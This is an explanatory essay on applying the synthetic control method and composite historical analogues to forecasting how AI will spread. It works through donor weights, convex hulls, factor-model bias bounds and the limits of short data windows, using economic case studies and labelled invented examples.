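# Synthetic control and composite historical analogues for forecasting AI

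## What is a synthetic control, and why apply it to a new technology?

The synthetic control method is a statistical technique for estimating how one unusual case would have developed under other circumstances. The researcher uses a weighted average of comparison cases as a stand-in for the case of interest. Economists devised the method for events that affect one large unit once, such as a tobacco law in a single American state, because such events provide too few examples for ordinary regression. Since it first appeared in 2003, researchers have used it to study gun laws, minimum wages, immigration and organised crime. *Using Synthetic Controls* (Abadie, 2021), a practical guide by one of the method's inventors, lists government agencies, think tanks and consulting firms as users too.

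There is only one history of artificial intelligence to learn from, and most of it hasn't happened yet, so people who want to know how fast AI will spread, or how much it will change, look to other technologies. A more systematic way to do this is to use the synthetic control method to build a weighted blend of past technologies, perhaps part electricity and part internet, and see how the blend developed next. Weather forecasters and market researchers also blend past cases, but by other rules. A composite analogue is a forecast that combines several past cases into one comparison, whatever the rule for the weights.

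### One precedent at a time

Most arguments about AI that draw on history use a single precedent. Writers who expect AI to raise productivity across the economy tend to compare it to electricity. Those who worry about control and arms races compare it to nuclear weapons, and some use that comparison to propose an international AI agency or an AI "Manhattan Project".

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor make an influential case that AI is a "normal" technology, a category in which they include even electricity and the internet. They contrast this with the view of AI as something like a separate species, autonomous and perhaps superintelligent. Their forecast distinguishes between new AI methods, the products companies build from them, and the adoption of those products by people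 and firms, each of which moves at its own pace. Because adoption is slow, they expect the large economic and social effects to take decades. They present this as the median outcome and put no probabilities on it.

Narayanan often illustrates the delay with the electrification of factories. In an interview written up by the technology publisher O'Reilly, he said that early attempts at electrification brought little advantage to plants organized around one central source of steam power. The large gains came later, once owners had rearranged the factory floor around many small motors. In a conference keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) rejects comparing AI to the Manhattan Project because the comparison implies that the first country to reach some capability milestone will collect the economic reward. He sees the obstacles as lying outside the laboratory, in unreliable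 AI agents, the work of connecting old systems to new ones, and regulation.

So Narayanan prefers one precedent to another because he already holds a theory of how technology changes society, and someone with a different theory will choose differently. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, trace much of the dispute over whether AI will transform society to such disagreements, which concern the history of technological change more than AI itself. They also describe an early failed attempt to extrapolate from a single series. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams based a general law of acceleration on the rate at which coal extraction doubled, and he later extended the law to human thought. He concluded that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

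Even a well-chosen precedent matches a new technology only in some respects. Electricity resembles AI in its range of uses and its need for complementary inventions. But electrification required running wires to every home, whereas AI uses existing data networks, and many AI services have a free tier, which electricity never had. The internet is closer to AI on both counts, but it reached people more slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, note that people took up dial-up internet gradually, as computers got cheaper and websites multiplied, whereas new AI capabilities reach users at once. They think this has probably made diffusion slightly faster, though the speedup feels much larger. Lambert (2026), in *When will average people feel AI’s impact?*, thinks the Industrial Revolution matches AI in the scale of the technical change but not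 in how most people encounter that change.

A blend of these precedents might do better than any one of them alone, if the ways in which one is too slow offset the ways in which another is too fast. Whether they do is an empirical question that economists have some experience testing.

### The Basque study

Before synthetic controls, economists used their judgement to choose which places to compare. The best-known example is David Card's study of the Mariel boatlift of 1980, when about 125,000 Cubans left for the United States and Miami's labour force grew by about 7%. Card compared Miami with Atlanta, Houston, Los Angeles and Tampa-St. Petersburg, explaining his choice of cities in a footnote, and found no discernible effect on wages or unemployment. Abadie objects that studies like this rely on "informal statements of affinity" between the cases. Most comparisons between AI and electricity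 rely on them too. Using formal weights does not always change the answer. Giovanni Peri and Vasil Yasenov later redid the Miami study with a synthetic control and reached a similar conclusion.

*The Economic Costs of Conflict* (Abadie and Gardeazabal, 2003) was the first study to use synthetic control. It examined the Basque Country, a rich industrial region of northern Spain where the separatist group ETA killed its first victim in 1968 and began large-scale attacks in the mid-1970s. Over the following decades, the region fell from third to sixth among Spain's 17 regions in output per person. Terrorism was an obvious possible cause, but all of Spain went through a slump in the same years, and the Basque Country had already differed from the rest of the country. Abadie and Gardeazabal therefore built a substitute from a weighted average of the other 16 regions. The best match to the Basque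 Country of the 1960s was about 85% Catalonia and 15% Madrid. Output per person in the real region and its substitute followed similar paths until 1975. The real region then fell behind, by as much as 12% at the worst point and by roughly 10% over the 1980s and 1990s. Abadie and Gardeazabal interpreted that gap as the economic cost of the conflict.

The study illustrates most of the vocabulary. The Basque Country is the *target case*, which econometricians call the treated unit. The 16 other regions form the *donor pool*, and each is a donor. The shares, 0.85 and 0.15, are the *donor weights*. In the standard method, the weights are never negative and sum to one, and a computer finds the set that gives the closest match. The weighted average is the *synthetic control*. It is chosen to match the target on *attributes*, which are measured characteristics that ought to predict the outcome. The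 match covers a *matching window*, a period in the target's history before the period of interest, here the 1960s.

| Attribute in the 1960s | Basque Country | Synthetic control | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per person (1986 US dollars) | 5,285 | 5,271 | 3,633 |
| People per square kilometre | 247 | 196 | 66 |
| Industry's share of production | 45.1% | 37.6% | 26.6% |
| Investment as a share of output | 24.7% | 21.6% | 21.8% |
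| Illiteracy in the working-age population | 3.3% | 7.7% | 11.7% |

The synthetic control matches the Basque Country well on income but unevenly on other measures. On investment, it comes no closer than the Spanish average does. On industry, it falls well short because the Basque Country was the most industrial region in Spain, and no average of the other regions can exceed the highest of them. A synthetic control for AI will have the same problem if AI is more extreme than every earlier technology in some respect.

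A synthetic control's weights are visible, so anyone can dispute them. In the textbook chapter *Synthetic Control*, Scott Cunningham imagines a seminar where someone learns that Idaho makes up 30% of a synthetic California and calls the idea absurd. An ordinary regression might have given Idaho a larger weight, or even a negative one, without anyone there knowing. Visible weights would also help arguments about AI. If a composite analogue for AI gives electricity a 40% weight, a critic can ask why it isn't 20%, which is more precise than disputing the claim that "AI is like electricity."

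### From a counterfactual to a forecast

Moving the method from regions to technologies changes what it estimates. Abadie and Gardeazabal wanted to estimate a *counterfactual*, the path the Basque economy would have taken without terrorism, which nobody can observe. A forecaster wants to estimate the path AI will take. One advantage of forecasting is that the estimate can eventually be measured against what happened, so the size of the error will be known.

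The forecaster is worse off in another respect, because a new technology has no contemporary that can serve as a control. The synthetic Basque Country of 1985 combines the real Catalonia and the real Madrid of 1985, which were part of the same Spanish economy as the target. Cunningham lists it as a strength of the method that such a control "does not project forward from historical data". The internet, personal computers and smartphones are all much further along than AI, so their position today is weak evidence of where a four-year-old technology will be in 2032.

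The remedy is to align the technologies by *technology age*, the number of years since a technology's first mass-market launch, instead of by calendar year. If generative AI launched with ChatGPT's release in November 2022, it has just reached age four. The researcher fits the weights by comparing its first four years with each donor's first four years, then applies those weights to the donors' later years. As an invented example, suppose the internet gets a weight of 0.6 and the personal computer 0.4, and that at age ten the internet had reached 50% of households and the computer 30%. The forecast for AI at age ten would be 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 30, or 42% of households.

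Applying the method to a new technology with donors from different decades weakens it in two ways. The donors were not exposed to the same recessions and wars as the target or as one another, so their average no longer reflects the shocks that donors from the same period would have shared. There is also less data to match on. Abadie and Gardeazabal could check that their two paths stayed close from 1955 to 1975, while generative AI has only a few years of data, all from the early stage when nearly every successful technology grows quickly.

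Some studies apply synthetic controls to AI in the original way, for instance to estimate how a chatbot's release changed traffic to a particular website. In that case, the website is the target and AI is the intervention.

### The composite as a forecast and as a null hypothesis

Using a composite as a forecast means assuming that AI will develop as its donors did. If every donor grew, slowed and levelled off, the weighted average will level off too, whatever the weights. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, accepts that single technologies follow such curves but, as Fisher and Severini explain, he expects each technology to build on the last, so that progress as a whole keeps accelerating. A reader who thinks AI will produce its own successors can fairly object that building a composite from finished technologies rules this out in advance. Narayanan allows for a related exception in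 his keynote, where he holds that the normal-technology framework applies unless there is some discontinuity, such as AI systems that improve themselves.

The same limitation is useful for testing whether AI is historically normal. A composite can serve as a *null hypothesis*, the default assumption that a researcher tries to reject. Here the assumption is that AI develops as some mixture of earlier technologies did. The distance between AI and that mixture, which a forecaster would treat as error, measures how unusual AI is.

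Writers still disagree about whether AI will change society so completely that analogies with past technologies fail. The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), an interview with Narayanan, starts from this question. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), from the newsletter How to Think About Technology, Lee Vinsel describes people taking up generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable". An essay from the same year on the forum LessWrong is titled *AI is not normal technology*. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor call their framework a "historically grounded default" against which readers can compare more exceptional accounts. This is close to a null hypothesis, but they attach no numbers to it. Their concrete predictions are about the limits of AI's abilities, for example that it will not meaningfully outperform trained human teams at forecasting elections.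 A composite would give the default a year-by-year path.

People already run a crude version of this test. A popular chart shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in about two months, far faster than Instagram, Facebook, Twitter, Spotify and Netflix. Narayanan and Kapoor object that the first three were of little use until a person's friends had joined, that Spotify began by invitation only, and that Netflix launched with a small catalogue and a subscription fee. They add that a two-month count includes people who were just curious, and that two months is too short for anyone to have changed how they work. In synthetic control terms, the chart has a badly chosen donor pool and a very short window, so its gap is hard to interpret.

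Even with better donors, a gap between AI and the composite could have more than one explanation. AI may advance faster because of something about AI itself, or because it arrived when billions of people already carried internet-connected devices. The choice of outcome matters too. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing fast, so a composite of adoption or productivity would test at least the part of their view about speed, while one of technical performance would not. Because the researcher fits the weights to AI's own early years, a fast start shifts weight towards the fastest donors, and the composite then hides some of what is unusual about AI. The difference becomes visible only if AI later departs from the path of those donors, or if it began so fast that no mixture of past technologies can match even its first few years.

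## How are the donor weights chosen?

The donor weights are the solution to a small optimisation problem. Apart from a square root that doesn't affect the answer, Abadie writes the problem as

$$\text{minimise}\quad \sum_{h=1}^{k} v_h\left(x_h-\sum_{j=1}^{J}w_j\,x_{hj}\right)^{2}\qquad\text{subject to}\quad w_j\ge 0\ \text{ and }\ \sum_{j=1}^{J}w_j=1$$

Here $J$ is the number of donors and $k$ the number of attributes. The target's value on attribute $h$ is $x_h$, donor $j$'s value is $x_{hj}$, and $w_j$ is the weight on donor $j$. The inner sum is the composite's value on attribute $h$, and the bracket is the difference between the target and the composite on that attribute. The attribute weight $v_h$ sets how much that difference counts. Economists refer to the attribute weights together as V, the matrix with those weights on its diagonal.

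The two constraints keep the composite within the range of its donors on every attribute and in its forecast for any later year. Abadie points out that weights summing to one make sense only for quantities that don't grow with the size of the unit, such as prices or income per person. For technologies, that means using the share of households that have adopted something rather than the number of users. No weighted average of user counts can correct for the much smaller population that limited the number of telephone users in 1900.

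### An invented example

Suppose someone gives AI and three past technologies scores out of ten on two attributes. The scores are invented only to show the arithmetic.

| | Speed of spread | Degree of state control |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 2 | 3 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1 | 10 |
| Internet | 8 | 2 |
| AI | 6 | 4 |

The three weights must sum to one and give the composite a score of 6 on speed and 4 on state control. The only weights that meet these three conditions are 2/41 for electricity, 10/41 for nuclear weapons and 29/41 for the internet, or about 0.05, 0.24 and 0.71. On speed this gives (2 × 2 + 10 × 1 + 29 × 8)/41 = 6, and on state control (2 × 3 + 10 × 10 + 29 × 2)/41 = 4. The composite matches both targets exactly, so the attribute weights make no difference.

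Nuclear weapons are further from AI than electricity is on both attributes, yet their weight is five times as large. They are the only donor with a state-control score above 4, so every exact match must include them. A donor's weight measures how much it contributes to the blend, not how closely it resembles the target, so these weights don't mean that AI is "a quarter nuclear weapons".

Now suppose AI spreads faster than any of the donors and scores 9 on speed. The three conditions still have a solution, with weights of −22/41 for electricity, 13/41 for nuclear weapons and 50/41 for the internet, but the method doesn't allow negative weights. If both attributes count equally, the best permitted composite is about 0.08 nuclear weapons and 0.92 internet. It scores 7.4 on speed and 2.6 on state control, compared with 9 and 4 for AI.

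### Why few donors receive any weight

If speed is plotted on the horizontal axis and state control on the vertical axis, the three donors are the corners of a triangle. Every weighted average of them lies on or inside this triangle, which is called their *convex hull*. The first version of AI, at (6, 4), is inside the triangle. The second, at (9, 4), is outside it to the right, so the minimisation finds the nearest point of the triangle, called the projection onto the hull. That point lies on the edge between the internet and nuclear weapons, so electricity, the third corner, has a weight of zero.

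The same thing happens with more attributes, except that the hull is a many-sided solid with one dimension for each attribute. The nearest point to an outside target lies on one of the flat faces, and only the donors at the corners of that face receive weight. Barring coincidences, such as three donors lying exactly in a line, the number of donors with weight never exceeds the number of attributes. *Synthetic Controls in Action* (Abadie and Vives-i-Bastida, 2022) explains that targets often lie outside the hull once there are even a moderate number of attributes. Each added attribute gives the target another way to be unusual. Econometricians call the resulting weights *sparse*, and sparse weights are convenient because the reader has only a handful of donors to assess.

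A target inside the hull creates the opposite problem, because several blends may match it exactly. If we add a fourth invented donor, the personal computer, with scores of 6 and 2, then a blend of 0.25 nuclear weapons, 0.125 personal computer and 0.625 internet matches AI's original scores exactly. So do the earlier blend that included electricity and any mixture of the two blends. These blends could lead to different forecasts, but the minimisation doesn't favour any of them. One later version of the method breaks the tie by penalising weight on donors that are individually far from the target.

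### West Germany

The standard teaching example comes from a 2015 study by Abadie, Alexis Diamond and Jens Hainmueller of how reunification with East Germany in 1990 affected output per person in West Germany. Their donor pool was 16 other members of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies. The synthetic West Germany was 0.42 Austria, 0.22 United States, 0.16 Japan, 0.11 Switzerland and 0.09 Netherlands, and the other 11 countries had weights of zero.

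In *Erratum*, published ten years later, Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller (2025) corrected two errors in their table of attributes. They had labelled output per person as 2002 dollars when the figures were in current dollars, and a coding error had distorted the OECD averages. Neither correction changed the weights. The table gives the corrected figures, along with those for Austria, the single country most like West Germany.

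| Attribute in the 1980s | West Germany | Synthetic control | Austria | OECD average, weighted by population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output per person (current US dollars, adjusted for price levels) | 15,809 | 15,802 | 14,817 | 15,038 |
| Trade openness | 56.8 | 56.9 | 74.6 | 35.3 |
| Inflation rate | 2.6 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 5.7 |
| Industry share | 34.5 | 34.4 | 35.5 | 34.2 |
| Schooling | 55.5 | 55.2 | 60.9 | 44.4 |
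| Investment rate | 27.0 | 27.0 | 26.6 | 25.7 |

The synthetic control matches West Germany almost exactly on every attribute except inflation. Because the match isn't exact, West Germany must lie just outside the donors' hull, and five donors for six attributes is within the limit. Output per person enters only as an average for 1981 to 1990, yet the composite follows West German output closely back to 1960. Abadie's explanation is that incomes in OECD countries rise and fall together, so a blend that matches in one decade tends to match in the others.

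In *Supplementary Appendix to Erratum*, Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller (2025) also looked for the best composites with fewer donors. The best pair was 0.76 Austria and 0.24 United States, and the best trio was 0.59 Austria, 0.26 United States and 0.15 Japan. When they adjusted output for inflation before fitting the weights, the five-donor composite hardly changed, but the best pair became 0.53 Austria and 0.47 United States, and the best trio became close to equal thirds. The weights in a composite of three or four past technologies are likely to be at least as sensitive to small decisions about the data.

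The optimisation also does not check the donor pool, which the researcher still picks by hand. Francis, in *A Replication of "Comparative Politics and the Synthetic Control Method"*, objects that the German study left out countries that did badly in the 1990s. This could make the synthetic West Germany grow too fast and the cost of reunification look too large. The same objection applies to a pool of past technologies if it contains only those that succeeded.

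### Regression and matching

Abadie shows that an ordinary linear regression also estimates the target's outcome as a weighted combination of the donors' outcomes, although researchers rarely report the weights. These weights sum to one, as in a synthetic control, but they can be negative. For West Germany, regression gives negative weights to Greece (−0.09), Portugal (−0.08), Italy (−0.05) and Spain (−0.01). Austria's weight drops to 0.26, and 15 of the 16 countries have nonzero weights.

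Regression weights always reproduce the target's attributes perfectly, even if the donors are nothing like the target, because the regression extrapolates beyond them. The perfect fit is therefore no evidence that the comparison is good. In the invented example, regression gives the fast-spreading AI the weights that the synthetic control ruled out (−0.54 for electricity, 0.32 for nuclear weapons and 1.22 for the internet). Because electricity's weight is negative, a faster spread of electricity in its later years would lower the forecast for AI, which would be hard to defend to a historian. The synthetic control for the same target visibly misses on both attributes, and Abadie advises against using the method when such misses are large.

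*Nearest-neighbour matching* puts a weight of 1 on the single most similar donor. For West Germany, that is Austria, which is much more open to trade and somewhat poorer. For AI in the invented example, it is the internet. Comparing AI with one past technology is nearest-neighbour matching done by judgement. Using a single donor does avoid *interpolation bias*, the error that can come from averaging dissimilar cases.

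*Entropy balancing*, which Hainmueller developed for studies with many people or firms in the comparison group, requires an exact match, as regression does, but allows only positive weights. Of the sets of weights that achieve the match, it chooses the one closest to equal weighting by minimising $\sum_j w_j \log w_j$. The logarithm keeps every weight above zero wherever the match permits, so the result isn't sparse. With the personal computer added to the invented donors, entropy balancing gives AI at (6, 4) weights of about 0.64 on the internet, 0.25 on nuclear weapons, 0.11 on the personal computer and 0.006 on electricity. It has no solution for AI at (9, 4), because no positive weights can match a point outside the hull.

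*Balancing, Regression, Difference-In-Differences and Synthetic Control Methods* (Doudchenko and Imbens, 2016) describes these approaches in one framework, where they differ mainly in how they restrict the weights. The paper's own estimator relaxes the two constraints and controls the weights by other means. The choice of restriction matters a great deal for a technology that is more extreme than its predecessors, because a synthetic control can't forecast anything outside the range of past technologies. Regression can produce such a forecast, but only under the assumption that the pattern among the donors continues in a straight line beyond them.

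### Choosing the attribute weights

When no exact match exists, V determines which attributes the composite matches more closely. For AI at (9, 4), increasing the share of nuclear weapons moves the composite closer on state control but further away on speed. If a miss on speed counts more than about 2.3 times as much as a miss on state control, the best composite is entirely internet. If state control counts for nearly everything, the share of nuclear weapons rises to almost a quarter.

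Researchers can set V by judgement or by a simple rule, such as weighting each attribute by one divided by its variance, which puts dollars, percentages and scores on a common scale. More often they fit V to the data with a two-level search. The inner level finds the donor weights for a given V by the minimisation above. The outer level tries many values of V and keeps the one whose donor weights best reproduce the target's outcome during part of the matching window.

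In the German study, Abadie and his co-authors used a form of this called cross-validation, which has four steps:

1. Split the matching window into an earlier training period and a later validation period.
2. For each candidate V, compute donor weights from the attributes in the training period.
3. Keep a V whose weights predict the target's outcome well in the validation period.
4. With that V fixed, recompute the donor weights from the most recent attributes.

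An attribute gets a large weight if it helps predict the outcome. The procedure needs enough history to split in two, but generative AI has only four years, so each half would cover two.

Cross-validation can also give more than one answer. Klößner, Kaul and colleagues (2018), in *Comparative politics and the synthetic control method revisited*, tried to reproduce the German results and found that they changed with the software package and even the order of the variables in the data file. Several different sets of attribute weights did equally well in the validation period, and arbitrary details of the computation determined which set the software returned. The effect was negligible for the main German estimate but substantial in several of the study's robustness checks.

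### Replacing the search with an exact list

In October 2026 Abadie and Yucheng Shang, both at MIT, published a method that avoids the search for V, in a paper also called *Synthetic Control*. They attribute the search's instability to two features of the two-level problem. The validation error, as a function of V, can have many low points, so a program that moves downhill may stop at one that isn't the lowest. The set of solutions can also change abruptly when an attribute's weight reaches exactly zero.

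The invented example has such a jump. As the weight on speed shrinks towards zero, the best composite for AI at (9, 4) approaches 0.25 nuclear weapons and 0.75 internet. At exactly zero, only state control matters, and many blends match AI's score on it perfectly. One is 6/7 electricity and 1/7 nuclear weapons, which has a speed score of 1.9, compared with AI's 9. The standard search could return that blend if it fit the validation years best.

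Abadie and Shang start from the donor weights instead. They identify which points on the hull could be nearest to the target under some V, and search only those. To pass the first test, visibility, a point must lie on a side of the hull that faces the target, with no part of the hull in between. In the triangle, only the edge between the internet and nuclear weapons faces AI at (9, 4).

The second test applies when V is diagonal, meaning that each attribute has a single weight. Along the visible edge, a composite with more than a quarter nuclear weapons scores above 4 on state control and still falls short on speed. Moving back towards the internet would reduce both misses, so no choice of attribute weights could make such a composite the best fit. Abadie and Shang turn this reasoning into a check on the signs of the misses, which works in any number of dimensions. Finitely many pieces of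 the hull pass, so a computer can find the lowest validation error on each piece and choose the composite with the lowest of all, which is certain to be the best overall.

They applied this to the effect of California's 1988 tobacco-control programme on cigarette sales, a well-known early use of synthetic controls with 38 donor states and seven attributes. The hull of the donors has 26,282 faces, counting corners, edges and their higher-dimensional equivalents. Of these, 3,839 are visible from California, and 226 remain attainable under a diagonal V. The program finds the optimum in under a second, while existing packages can take several minutes and aren't guaranteed to find it. The exact weights are 0.335 Utah, 0.236 Nevada, 0.202 Montana, 0.160 Colorado and 0.068 Connecticut, each within 0.004 of the published ones, so the old search had worked well in this case.

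Four of the seven attribute weights behind this result are exactly zero: those on income, beer consumption, and cigarette sales in 1980 and 1988. Abadie and Shang show that every diagonal V consistent with these donor weights has the same four zeros. The match therefore depends only on the cigarette price, the share of young people, and cigarette sales in 1975. A long list of attributes in a published study can mislead readers about how many of them affected the donor weights.

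V can also have off-diagonal entries, which let it account for combinations of misses. For example, it can penalise a composite more heavily for being both too slow and too lightly regulated. The composite can then land on any point on the visible sides of the hull, which allows a closer fit to the validation years but raises the risk of fitting noise. In the California study, the more general V keeps the same five states but cuts Colorado's weight from 0.16 to 0.03 and raises Montana's from 0.20 to 0.30. The estimated fall in sales hardly changes, going from 19.0 to 19.8 packs per person a year.

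The German weights change much more. Abadie and Shang fitted them to attributes from the 1970s, so they aren't directly comparable with the published weights, which use the 1980s. Austria's weight falls from 0.51 with a diagonal V to 0.19 with the more general V, and the Netherlands, Norway and Belgium replace the United States and Australia among the donors. The estimated cost of reunification stays about the same, because rich economies grow along such similar paths that different blends of them give similar results. Past technologies spread along much less similar paths, so an equally large change in the weights could alter a forecast for AI considerably.

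## When does a close fit to the past predict the future?

A composite may match a technology's first four years because the same forces drive both, or because random errors in the data happen to make them look alike. The match is evidence about year ten only in the first case. *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies* (Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller, 2010), the original paper on California's tobacco programme, sets out a model of how outcomes arise and works out how wrong a well-fitting synthetic control could be if that model holds.

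### The factor model

The model gives the outcome of unit $j$ in period $t$ as

$$Y_{jt}=\delta_t+\theta_t Z_j+\lambda_t\mu_j+\varepsilon_{jt}$$

In the tobacco study, the outcome is cigarette sales per person in one state in one year, and the terms have the following meanings:

- $\delta_t$ is a change that affects every state equally, such as a national decline in smoking.
- $Z_j$ stands for the state's measured attributes, such as its share of young people, and $\theta_t$ is the effect of those attributes in year $t$.
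- $\mu_j$ stands for lasting attributes that nobody has measured, perhaps how much people in the state worry about their health. Their effect in year $t$ is $\lambda_t$, which can grow or shrink over time.
- $\varepsilon_{jt}$ is a random shock to one state in one year, and averages zero.

Economists call $\lambda_t$ a common factor because it affects every state, in proportion to that state's $\mu_j$. An older method, difference-in-differences, assumes that $\lambda_t$ never changes, so unmeasured attributes affect the level of sales but not the trend.

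A composite that matched the target on both $Z$ and $\mu$ would be right on average in every later year, because only random shocks would separate it from the target. Researchers can match $Z$ directly, but they can't see $\mu$, so they have to match it indirectly, through the history of the outcome.

### Why a long match is hard to get by luck

Suppose a composite matches the target exactly on the measured attributes and on the outcome in every year of the matching window. The terms in $\delta$ and $Z$ then cancel. For each year $s$ in the window, this leaves

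$$\lambda_s\Big(\mu_1-\sum_j w_j\mu_j\Big)=\sum_j w_j\varepsilon_{js}-\varepsilon_{1s}$$

where unit 1 is the target. The left side is the effect of any mismatch on the unmeasured attributes, and the right side contains only random shocks. A composite with the wrong $\mu$ can therefore match the target only if the shocks offset the mismatch by the right amount every year. That can easily happen for two or three years. California's window had 19 years, and the synthetic California typically missed actual sales by less than two packs per person, while sales fell from 127 packs in 1975 to 90 in 1988. Luck is a poor explanation for a match that close and that long.

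Some bias remains even so. Future shocks average zero, and so do the target's own past shocks. The donors' past shocks don't, because the fitting procedure favours donors whose shocks happened to push them towards the target. Abadie and colleagues derive an upper bound on the resulting bias. In its simplest form it is

$$|\text{bias}|\;\le\;\frac{\bar\lambda^{2}F}{\xi}\;\bar\sigma\,\sqrt{\frac{J}{T_0}}$$

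Here $\bar\sigma$ is the size of the donors' random shocks, $J$ the number of donors, $T_0$ the number of periods in the window and $F$ the number of unmeasured factors. The bound falls as the window gets longer and rises with noisier data or more donors. The number of donors matters less in versions of the bound that assume more about the shocks. All else equal, shortening the window from California's 19 years to AI's four multiplies the bound by about 2.2. The actual bias could be much smaller than the bound.

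For technologies, the first fraction may be a bigger problem than the number of years. $\bar\lambda$ is the largest effect that any unmeasured factor has in any year, including the forecast years. With a single factor, $\xi$ is essentially its average squared effect during the matching window. The fraction is therefore very large if a factor has little effect during that window but a large effect later.

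The final level of adoption is such a factor. Two hypothetical technologies could both start at about 1% of households and follow S-shaped curves with the same initial growth rate, but level off at 90% and 30%. Over the next four years, the first would reach 1.8%, 3.2%, 5.7% and 9.8%, and the second 1.7%, 3.0%, 5.0% and 8.1%. Ordinary survey error could hide differences of that size, but by year ten the first would have reached 74% and the second 28%. A composite could therefore match AI's first four years almost perfectly and have the wrong final level. If the final level is the unmeasured factor, the fraction in the bound exceeds 2,000, compared with 1 for a factor whose effect is the same every year.

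### How a short match succeeds by chance

*Synthetic Control Misconceptions* (Pickett, Hill and Cowan, 2026) gives an example of an exact match that doesn't predict the future. The target's outcome is 1 plus a random shock, and every donor's outcome is 0 plus a random shock, with all shocks drawn from a standard normal distribution. The composite is fitted to a single period. With enough donors, some will have had a large positive shock in that period, and a weighted average of these and the others can match the target exactly. In later periods the composite averages 0, while the target still averages 1.

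Adding years and donors to this example shows how much each matters. Suppose the target equals 1 every year. A weighted average of donors can match it every year only if at least one donor averages 1 or more over the whole window. The chance of an exact match is therefore at most the chance that some donor has such an average.

| Length of window | 3 donors | 10 donors | 38 donors |
|---|---|---|---|
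| 1 year | 40% | 82% | 99.9% |
| 4 years | 7% | 21% | 58% |
| 19 years | under 0.03% | under 0.03% | under 0.03% |

In practice, forecasters accept approximate matches, which are easier to get by luck. Nearly all early adoption figures also rise, and rising series can match one another without having anything else in common. Searching dozens of past technologies for a blend that fits four years of AI data is therefore risky. Abadie recommends leaving out any donor the researcher already considers unsuitable, because a larger pool makes a spurious fit easier to find.

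The bound also applies only to an exact match, which is rare over a long window of noisy data. Ferman and Pinto (2019), in *Synthetic Controls with Imperfect Pre-Treatment Fit*, show that when the match is imperfect and the donors are few, the weights generally don't converge to the right blend of unmeasured attributes, however long the window. This is because the donors' outcomes are noisy measures of those attributes, and the procedure fits the noise too. Ferman's later paper, *On the Properties of the Synthetic Control Estimator with Many Periods* (2019), shows that the bias can disappear under certain conditions when there are many periods and many donors, but forecasters of AI have neither.

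### Getting more from four years of data

Monthly data would give AI about 48 observations instead of four. But the proof of the bound assumes that shocks are independent from one period to the next, and a burst of publicity that lifts usage for half a year affects six monthly figures. The 48 monthly figures would therefore contain less information than 48 independent observations. They would still cover only the start of the curve, where the ceiling has little effect.

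Another option is to match several outcomes at once, such as use at home, use at work and spending. In *mRSC*, Amjad, Misra and colleagues (2019) treat each extra outcome as additional history for the one they want to forecast. When they predicted weekly sales at Walmart stores from very short histories, this cut the error to between a seventh and a fifth of the error from using a single outcome. The approach requires the same donor weights to suit every outcome. *Using Multiple Outcomes to Improve the Synthetic Control Method* (2023) describes how averaging the outcomes fails when their underlying components move in opposite directions and cancel out. Adoption and price often do this, because more people buy a technology when it gets cheaper.

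Starting AI's history earlier, say with the image-recognition systems of 2012, would also lengthen the window. But the model assumes that each unit's attributes stay fixed, and AI may have had different attributes when it was a research technology that few people used directly than it had as a consumer chatbot. Economists call such a change a *structural break*. Ferman and Pinto point out that a longer window can increase the bias if the model fits the earlier years badly. Abadie suggests giving recent measurements more weight, which reduces the effect of a break but loses some of the benefit of the longer history.

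A short window is enough under one model. Abadie and colleagues show that matching a single year gives an unbiased estimate if next year's outcome depends only on this year's outcome, measured attributes and random shocks, and if that dependence is linear and the same for every unit. For technologies, this would mean that two products with equal adoption and measured attributes at age four have the same expected future, whatever else differs between them. The two invented technologies above don't meet this condition unless someone has measured the ceiling or something that predicts it.

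### Aligning technologies by age

In the tobacco study, $t$ is a calendar year. The German study also relied on rich economies facing the same oil prices and recessions in the same years. If a researcher instead aligns technologies by age, $t$ is that age, and $\delta_4$ is the effect common to all technologies in their fourth year, whether that year was 1886 or 2026. The shared factors then describe a shared life cycle. Technologies can differ in how strongly they follow it, but only in ways that a fixed set of attributes can explain.

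This is a much stronger assumption. A recession reaches Austria and Germany through trade and finance, but nothing comparable connects the fourth year of electricity to the fourth year of AI. The only reason to expect similar paths is that similar processes may be at work, such as people copying their neighbours or prices falling as production grows. Those processes can run differently when incomes, credit and communications differ.

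Calendar shocks also remain in the data after alignment. The Great Depression reached American radio at about age nine, and the dot-com crash reached the consumer internet at about age six. Abadie notes that a good synthetic control cancels out volatility that all units share, so only volatility specific to one unit is a problem. Alignment by age turns shared shocks, such as recessions and wars, into random shocks to individual donors, which increases $\bar\sigma$ and therefore the bound.

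*A Synthetic Business Cycle Approach to Counterfactual Analysis with Nonstationary Macroeconomic Data* (Shi, Xi and Xie, 2025) argues that countries plausibly share short-run fluctuations, as they did in the recession of 2008–09, but that each country's long-run trend depends mostly on its own institutions, workforce and technology. It therefore uses donors only for the fluctuations and forecasts the trend from the target's own history. This is a further reason for caution about a composite for AI, which has to take the trend from its donors because AI's own history is too short to supply one. Those donors also share no short-run fluctuations with AI.

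The alignment also depends on the launch dates. *Policy Analysis using Synthetic Controls in Continuous-Time* (2021) warns that the usual method typically breaks down when units are misaligned in time, and a technology's launch date is often debatable. For generative AI, it could be the release of ChatGPT in 2022 or the commercial release of GPT-3 in 2020. If adoption doubles every year or so, moving the launch date by two years changes the adoption level at any given age by a factor of about four.

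Forecasting with donors that have already finished can still work well. Amjad and colleagues used this approach in one-day cricket, in which a team bats for up to 300 balls. They treated each innings as a unit and the ball number as time, and drew on more than 4,700 innings played between 1999 and 2017. They forecast the rest of an innings from its first 180 balls. Across more than 750 test innings, the median error was 2.7% for forecasts 30 balls ahead and 5.1% for forecasts 120 balls ahead. Limiting the donors to past innings by the same team made the forecasts worse, so a wide donor pool helped here.

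Cricket suits the method much better than technology does. Every innings follows the same rules and has the same maximum length, there are thousands of donors, and the forecasters had already seen 60% of the balls. Four years would be 60% of AI's diffusion only if AI finished spreading in less than seven years.

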